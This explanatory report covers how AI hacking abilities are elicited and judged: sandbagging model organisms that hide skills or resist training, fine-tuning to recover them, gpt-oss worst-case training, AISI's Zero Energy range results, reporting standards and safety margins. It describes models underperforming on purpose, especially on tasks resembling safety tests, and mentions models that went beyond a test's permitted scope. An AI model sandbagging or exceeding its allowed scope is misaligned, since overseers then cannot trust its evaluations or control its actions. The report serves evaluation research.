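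Training on a single correct example worked far better, and raised Cedar's scores so much that the blue team changed its mind. But the team ran out of time before it could train any model on a hacking example. It trained Oak on reasoning and coding examples instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and concluded that Oak was probably benign. Oak did have a hidden hacking ability, but training on those examples did not reveal it.

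After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers trained Oak on one InterCode-CTF example. Its score rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 points when they supplied the password. By the formula above, training recovered about 270 percent of the hidden ability. The password may have brought out only part of Oak's ability, or Oak may have learned something new from the example, such as how to use the tools correctly.

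Benign models also improved after training, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Some of these gains may be luck, because the blue team tested each model at several stages of training and kept the best result. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do doesn't have to find out why it was doing badly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself when evaluating dangerous abilities.

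The game involved one blue team, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model, so we can't tell from the results how often each method would succeed. The red team had also trained its models directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think a model that sandbags for its own reasons could be easier to catch if it reasons about its strategy in writing, or harder to catch if it adapts to attempts to elicit its ability.

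### Models that resist training

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that a model shows during training, so a model could also keep an ability hidden by never showing it then. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built model organisms that do this. One of them passed about 65 percent of the checks on a set of coding problems under normal conditions, but about 20 percent when the problem looked like part of a safety test.

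Reinforcement learning raised the score of a weakly trained version but not of a strongly trained one. Supervised fine-tuning restored both to their normal level within about 100 training steps. The fine-tuning examples came from a smaller model, but Jang and colleagues kept only the good ones, which may be why they worked better than the weak examples in the 2024 study.

The experiment also shows the value of a control. Jang and colleagues argue that the same training should succeed on a model that isn't hiding anything, or on the same model in another context. Otherwise, an unchanged score might only mean that the training was faulty.

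Fine-tuning doesn't always work so well. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on four versions of a Mistral model. Two had an ordinary password lock, and two had a lock designed to be harder to remove. The models came from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), an earlier comparison of elicitation techniques that, according to Jang and colleagues, found fine-tuning methods generally the most effective. The table gives the four models' accuracy after each kind of elicitation.

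| Model organism | Five examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning | Training a few selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lock, base model | 57.8% | 28.2% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary lock, instruction-trained | 51.4% | 17.8% | 51.6% |
| Harder lock, base model | 26.8% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Harder lock, instruction-trained | 28.1% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

The last column shows their own method, which trains only the parts of the model whose connections to related parts weaken most when the model sandbags. As they stress, it recovers far more ability than full fine-tuning from models with an ordinary lock, but putting five examples in the prompt did about as well or better on those models. On the base model with the harder lock, fine-tuning did well and the five-example prompt did badly.

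The results of full fine-tuning also varied widely between runs, with a reported spread of ±17 points on the first model in the table. An evaluator who fine-tuned that model once and saw little improvement could have concluded that it had no hidden ability. It is safer to try several kinds of elicitation and to repeat any that involve training.

Methods that work on a model's internal activity have the practical drawback of requiring access to the model's weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone with that access can already use supervised fine-tuning.

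### How far the results apply to hacking agents

Most of these experiments used short questions or coding problems with answers that a program can check. Oak is the main exception, but even its tasks were only at high-school level. The most successful method is harder to use for a long attack on a network.

Supervised fine-tuning needs good examples. Someone can write out the solution to an easy CTF task in an hour or less, but a good record of a 32-step attack takes far more work, and perhaps nobody can produce one for a task beyond human experts. Greenblatt and colleagues identify this as the case where fine-tuning may be unreliable. According to Taylor and colleagues, examples from another model can also disrupt how a reasoning model thinks.

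Reinforcement learning can work without examples, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Rewarding only complete solutions would therefore take a very large number of tokens, though rewarding each completed step would reduce it.

The hidden ability in a model organism may also be unusually easy to recover, because its makers trained the model to do the task well and then added a switch to hide that ability. Natural failures have more varied causes, such as a missing tool or a cap that cuts off the model's reasoning. Le and colleagues found that the internal change they had to make depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging. Evaluators of an ordinary model don't know whether anything is suppressing its ability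 or, if so, what the cause is.

Researchers also learn little about scaffolds from password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues designed these models to test for ability that a prompt could bring out, and they warn that tools can extend what a model can do. A team may recover all of a locked ability and still fail to find a scaffold that would double an agent's solve rate.

A model organism, here a model deliberately trained to hide its hacking ability, can be a useful test of the evaluators. A developer could give it to the evaluation team along with the models it wants to test. If the team doesn't recover the hidden ability, the low scores it reports for the other models deserve little trust. Recovering it makes those scores somewhat more credible, but an ability that was not hidden on purpose could still be harder to find.

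### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Evaluators who train a model before testing it may give it an ability it didn't have. In the auditing game, training on one example of a winning tic-tac-toe game raised most models' scores to nearly 100 percent. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by learning the new but very narrow skill of repeating the example's moves.

The amount of training roughly indicates whether a model learned an ability or already had it. A single example of a solved hacking task can't contain much knowledge of hacking, so if the model then solves many different tasks, it probably had most of the knowledge already. Greenblatt and colleagues found a more extreme case by accident when they trained locked models on answers from the same weak model that the locked models were imitating. Performance still rose slightly on two of four tasks. The examples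 contained almost nothing new, so the training probably weakened the lock.

A better check is to give the same training to a control model known to lack the ability. To continue the invented example, suppose training raises the suspect model from 10 to 58 percent and the control from 10 to 25 percent. Teaching could then explain about 15 points of the suspect model's 48-point gain, and the other 33 would be evidence of hidden ability. If the control also reached 58 percent, the gain would not be evidence of hidden ability.

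This comparison assumes that both models learn equally fast. A smaller model is an easy control to find, but it may learn more slowly, which would make the suspect model seem to have hidden more ability than it did. Researchers would have trouble obtaining a control of the same size because they would have to prove that it lacks the ability. When Taylor and colleagues made their benign models, they had no reliable way to confirm that a model had lost an ability, so they only allowed benign models whose scores had fallen by at most five points.

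The distinction matters a great deal to someone testing whether a model is sandbagging, but much less to someone testing a model before releasing its weights, because attackers will be able to train the model too.

### OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking

OpenAI faced that decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

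For hacking, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 CTF tasks, giving it a command line and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions, used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept a set of professional-level tasks for the final test. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges.

After the training, the model's score on professional tasks rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it still scored below OpenAI's o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs, or letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps, never added more than four points. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per task to solve 75 percent of the professional set.

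Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small effect. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped, because the trained model didn't try to use it in 74 percent of cases and found something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with tools and giving up on promising approaches. Gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in agent skills, so they were not surprised that a little more training, aimed at hacking, changed so little.

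This is better evidence than a low score from prompting alone, because a capable team put substantial effort into training and tried several methods. But some of the failures sound like problems a scaffold could fix. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang and colleagues got large gains from a later model by making it continue when it would otherwise have stopped. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold was simple, that more elaborate ones have helped in other studies, and that their training tasks covered only some of the relevant skills.

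The comparison with o3 is more robust than the estimate of gpt-oss's limit. O3 did not receive the extra training, so the test favoured gpt-oss, and o3 still did better. If gpt-oss had done better, the unequal treatment would have been a serious flaw, because the extra training alone could have explained the result.

The experiment also had no control to show whether its training could bring out hidden hacking ability. The same general approach raised scores on biology tests, so the training clearly could change the model, but much of that gain came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, neither of which helped with hacking. Wallace and colleagues could have trained a copy of gpt-oss to hide part of its hacking ability and then applied the same reinforcement learning to it. If that had restored the hidden ability, the small gain in the real test would have been stronger evidence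 that the model had little more hacking ability to bring out.

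## Reporting the result and using it in a safety decision

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, without human help. Only one of 12 runs was as fast as the five hours that many headlines reported. Those headlines also left out most of what a reader would need to judge how dangerous the models are.

### What the agents had to do

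Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to Help Net Security, the network has separate parts for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that guards individual machines. AISI did not plant a route to the goal, as it had in earlier ranges.

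The agents started on a machine with security tools and a network connection but no login details. AISI told them the goal but gave no hints. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, an agent succeeded if it supplied the correct password hash (a scrambled form of a password) for an administrator account in the research network.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
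|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the agent didn't cause the problem. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate from 100 to 92 percent.

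The solve times in the press differ because they describe different runs. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives 5 hours and 18 minutes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this was the fastest run, at a cost of about $50, and that the median run took about 15 hours. The fastest time tends to fall as evaluators add runs, even if the agent stays the same. The fastest run is the relevant figure for a security team that wants to know how little time it might have, while the median is better for estimating an attacker's costs.

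### What a report must state

With the main conditions added, the headline about GPT-6.2 Astra would read roughly as follows:

> A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards and internet access switched off, reached the goal in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy. It had no login details but started with more internal access than AISI intended, and no people defended the network. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78 percent.

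The last figure allows for luck, because an agent with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

To compare this result with another agent's, a reader would also need to know the scaffold, the token cap and how many setups AISI tried before the final runs. Readers need the same details to compare any hacking scores.

| What to report | Why it matters |
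|---|---|
| Exact model version | Two versions with the same name can differ in ability |
| Scaffold, tools and information supplied | They may reveal the model's ability or do part of the task |
| Attempts per task | One success in ten attempts is different from one in one |
| Limits on tokens, time and money | A low cap can turn a success into a failure |
| Safeguards on or off | With them on, the score also reflects refusals and blocked requests |
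| Excluded tasks and runs | Leaving out failures raises the percentage |
| Scoring rule | Teams disagree about what counts as solved |
| Number of setups tried, and on which tasks | The best of many scores is partly luck |
| Uncertainty | Small differences may mean nothing |

A report needs to identify the checkpoint (saved version) of a model as well as its name, because ability can change between checkpoints with the same name. No model had solved Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, until AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

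The scoring rule can vary even within one report. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a full attack. On a set of 22 shorter tasks, it reports that the model solved 20, or 91 percent, "at least once". An agent that succeeded in only 21 percent of its attempts at each task would also be expected to score 91 percent, given ten attempts at each. Readers cannot compare the two figures unless they know the number of attempts.

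Difficulty labels also need careful interpretation. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. Because the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, either the labels poorly reflect what is difficult for a model or the categories contain too few tasks to rank them reliably.

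AISI sets a good example in its graph of progress on the cyber range The Last Ones by stating how many runs each line is based on. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. The shaded bands show the lowest and highest results. They are useful but are not margins of error, because they tend to widen with more runs, while the uncertainty about the average shrinks.

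A report should also state what the agents were forbidden to do and whether they obeyed. In August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a test on simulated networks. OpenAI writes that there were 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

### What the result is a floor for

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is correct for the setup around the model, since AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The success rate on Zero Energy is already 12 out of 12, so any improvement would show up as faster and cheaper runs or as success on harder ranges.

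A success rate sets a lower bound on latent ability only for the task tested. Attacking a real, well-defended company is a different task, so the result is not a lower bound on what the models could do there. If that task is harder, their success rate could be much lower.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than AISI had planned or than a well-run company would be. A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The researchers call this "assumed compromise", as if an attacker were already inside. They also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and nobody was watching for intruders.

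Other conditions may have made the range harder than many real targets. It had no forgotten old systems and no employees for an attacker to deceive. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many live company networks. He warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. His view is sensible, though it is based on the NCSC's knowledge of how companies protect themselves as well as on the test.

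The faults in the range matter less for comparing the models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same favourable start, the router cannot be the reason it failed while the two Astra models succeeded. AISI plans to fix the network's isolation and test agents from both outside and inside the network, which will show how much of the success depended on where the agents started.

### From a success to a decision

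A success on a test becomes a reason to act when someone has decided in advance what level of ability is dangerous. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
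- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

AISI's researchers said their findings support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at this level. One simulated network cannot establish the first condition, which concerns many real systems. The second condition fits Zero Energy much better, because the agents received only a goal, formed and tested their own hypotheses, and built tools they needed. The word "complete" fits less well, because the router fault let them skip the entry from outside.

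OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September, using automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Zero Energy therefore gave independent support to an existing decision. OpenAI released the model despite the Critical rating. In its safety overview, it lists the protections it added, including stricter isolation during development, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything the model does. It also says that the model has these abilities "with the right tools and access", meaning when it runs in a suitable scaffold.

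The Zero Energy result doesn't show whether such protections are enough, because AISI switched the safeguards off. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply to the findings, which was that the public has a version with stricter safeguards and that customers must pass further checks to get wider access. Evaluators need one test without safeguards, to learn what someone could do after getting around them or stealing the model, and another with safeguards on, to learn how hard they are to get around. Evaluators should not lower the estimate of ability from the first test because the safeguards did well in the second.

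### From a failure to a decision

GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every run. If it was given 12 runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra was, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent. More runs would narrow this range, but only for the setup AISI used.

To conclude that a model isn't dangerous, evaluators must show that they searched widely, that they spent as much as a likely attacker would, and that the attacker couldn't supply what the agent lacked. If an agent fails only because it cannot get into the network from outside, a criminal can solve that problem by buying a stolen password. If it fails because it cannot work out how the internal systems are protected, an attacker would need expertise to help much.

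What an attacker knows about the target also matters. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, which discusses using AI for defence, says that a model's effectiveness depends heavily on the quality and relevance of the information it has about the organisation, such as source code and details of its security. The same information would presumably help an attacking agent. A test in which the agent starts with no such information is therefore weak evidence about an attack by a former employee.

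The tools available to attackers also change over time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027. However, AISI had warned earlier that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The 2027 forecast is plausible, but the measured lag is weak evidence for an exact date.

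### People with chatbots and agents on their own

Two studies by RAND, a research organisation, show how much results depend on what evaluators measure. In the earlier one, people worked on hacking challenges with help from chatbots from August 2025. They had up to eight hours for the harder challenges but almost never solved them. The study found no statistically significant uplift, meaning any difference AI made to people's performance was too small to distinguish from chance.

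In 2026, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in less than an hour, for a total of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges.

The difference between the two results does not measure how much uplift has grown. The first study compared people with and without AI, while the second recorded whether an agent succeeded and had no group of people working without it. The second study also used newer models, and ran them as agents that act on their own rather than as chatbots that give advice. Running the 2025 models as agents, and giving the 2026 models to people as chatbots, would show how much each change contributed.

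RAND's conclusion about novices is also an inference, since the researchers ran the agents themselves. The inference is fairly safe for these challenges, because the person running the agent had so little to do. It would be less safe for a long attack in which someone has to choose a target, notice that the agent has gone wrong and decide what to try next. In Zero Energy, AISI also did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

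Low scores from people assisted by AI can mislead a decision-maker as badly as low scores from an AI agent. Someone who had read only the first study might have concluded that AI gave novices little help with hacking, but within a year novices no longer needed to do most of the work themselves.

### How large a safety margin should be

If a test can miss ability, a developer should act before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. The distance between the two is a safety margin. Let $T$ be the score at which a model counts as dangerous and $\hat{E}$ the measured score. A cautious rule treats the model as safe only if

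$$\hat{E} + m_{\text{luck}} + m_{\text{setup}} + m_{\text{time}} < T$$

The three additions allow for chance, for better setups that the evaluators missed, and for improvements in scaffolds and tools before the next test.

Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 tasks and the dangerous level is 60 percent. Chance could have lowered the score by about 9 points. Outside teams have typically scored 12 points higher than the evaluators, and better scaffolds are likely to add 8 more before the next test. Adding these to the measured score gives 64 percent, so the model does not count as safe, even though it scored 25 points below the dangerous level.

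One could object that adding all three is too pessimistic, because independent errors partly cancel. Combining them as statisticians combine random errors gives

$$\sqrt{9^2 + 12^2 + 8^2} = 17$$

and a total of only 52, which would pass. But this method suits errors that could go either way. Better setups and later improvements both push the score up, so the 12 and the 8 belong in a straight sum. The objection applies only to the 9 points for chance, and even without them the total would be 55, uncomfortably close to the limit.

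Evaluators should base each allowance on evidence. They can estimate the allowance for luck from repeated runs, and the allowance for missed setups from how far an independent team raises the score or how much hidden ability they recover from a model organism. The allowance for time should reflect how accurate past forecasts have been. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and CursDeGuvernare reports that progress was faster than the institute forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year. An evaluator with that record should add a larger allowance than its latest forecast suggests.

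A margin in percentage points works badly on a test that agents either pass or fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, so no intermediate score gave warning of the change. Irregular's broader tests gave more warning, since GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded 27 percent of the time on average on CyScenarioBench. Evaluators can also build the margin into the test by giving the agent more help than an attacker would have, such as hints or a much larger budget. An agent that fails even with this help is further from being dangerous than one that fails without it.

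Such margins will be harder to set when tests include active defenders, which RAND recommends because CTF tasks and undefended ranges are nearly too easy for current models. The score will then also depend on the defenders' skill, so a low score may only reflect an unusually good security team.

### Rules on elicitation

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns some of this reasoning into commitments. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation for the most capable models, which may include scaffolds, tools, more computing during the test and fine-tuning. The elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could manage and reflect how people are expected to use the model. A developer that sells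 a model inside an elaborate coding agent would not meet this standard by testing it only in a bare loop.

The code also calls for a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments and improvements after the test. It gives no figure, so the margin can vary with the kind of risk, but a developer can also choose a small one unless someone checks the reasons for it.

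OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework takes a similar approach. Under it, OpenAI aims to estimate what the relevant attacker could get out of the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Both documents set a standard for how hard a developer should try to draw out a model's abilities, and outsiders can't judge whether a developer met it without seeing what the developer tried.

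### Disclosing the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three coding models with each of three harnesses, and they argue that nobody should compare agents without disclosing the harness. For a hacking test, disclosure could mean a description of the scaffold, the full settings and prompts, or the code and the records of every run. Disclosing more makes the test easier for others to repeat, but it also strengthens the objections to disclosure.

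Describing the settings takes little effort, since the evaluators chose them all and only have to write them down. Effort is a stronger reason not to publish every record. Twelve runs of typical length on Zero Energy come to nearly 900 million tokens, which someone would have to check for sensitive material. Rerunning the test with a second scaffold would add little to the expense of five months of work on the range. At the median price, another 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000.

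Misuse is the more serious worry, because a scaffold that helps evaluators find dangerous ability can also help attackers use it. How much disclosure adds to the danger depends on what attackers already have. RAND needed only a commercial coding agent and plain prompts, and describing such a setup tells attackers almost nothing new. Disclosure would add more danger if it described a scaffold that lets a cheap open model do what only Astra can do now, or the new techniques and tools that the Astra models developed on Zero Energy.

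Evaluators can publish the items in the table above without publishing the sensitive code or records. They can give those to a government institute or another evaluation team that can keep them secure and repeat the test. Under the EU code, developers already send their safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office. Confidential review leaves the public dependent on the reviewer's judgement, so the reviewer should at least publish whether it reproduced the score and whether it found a setup that scored higher.
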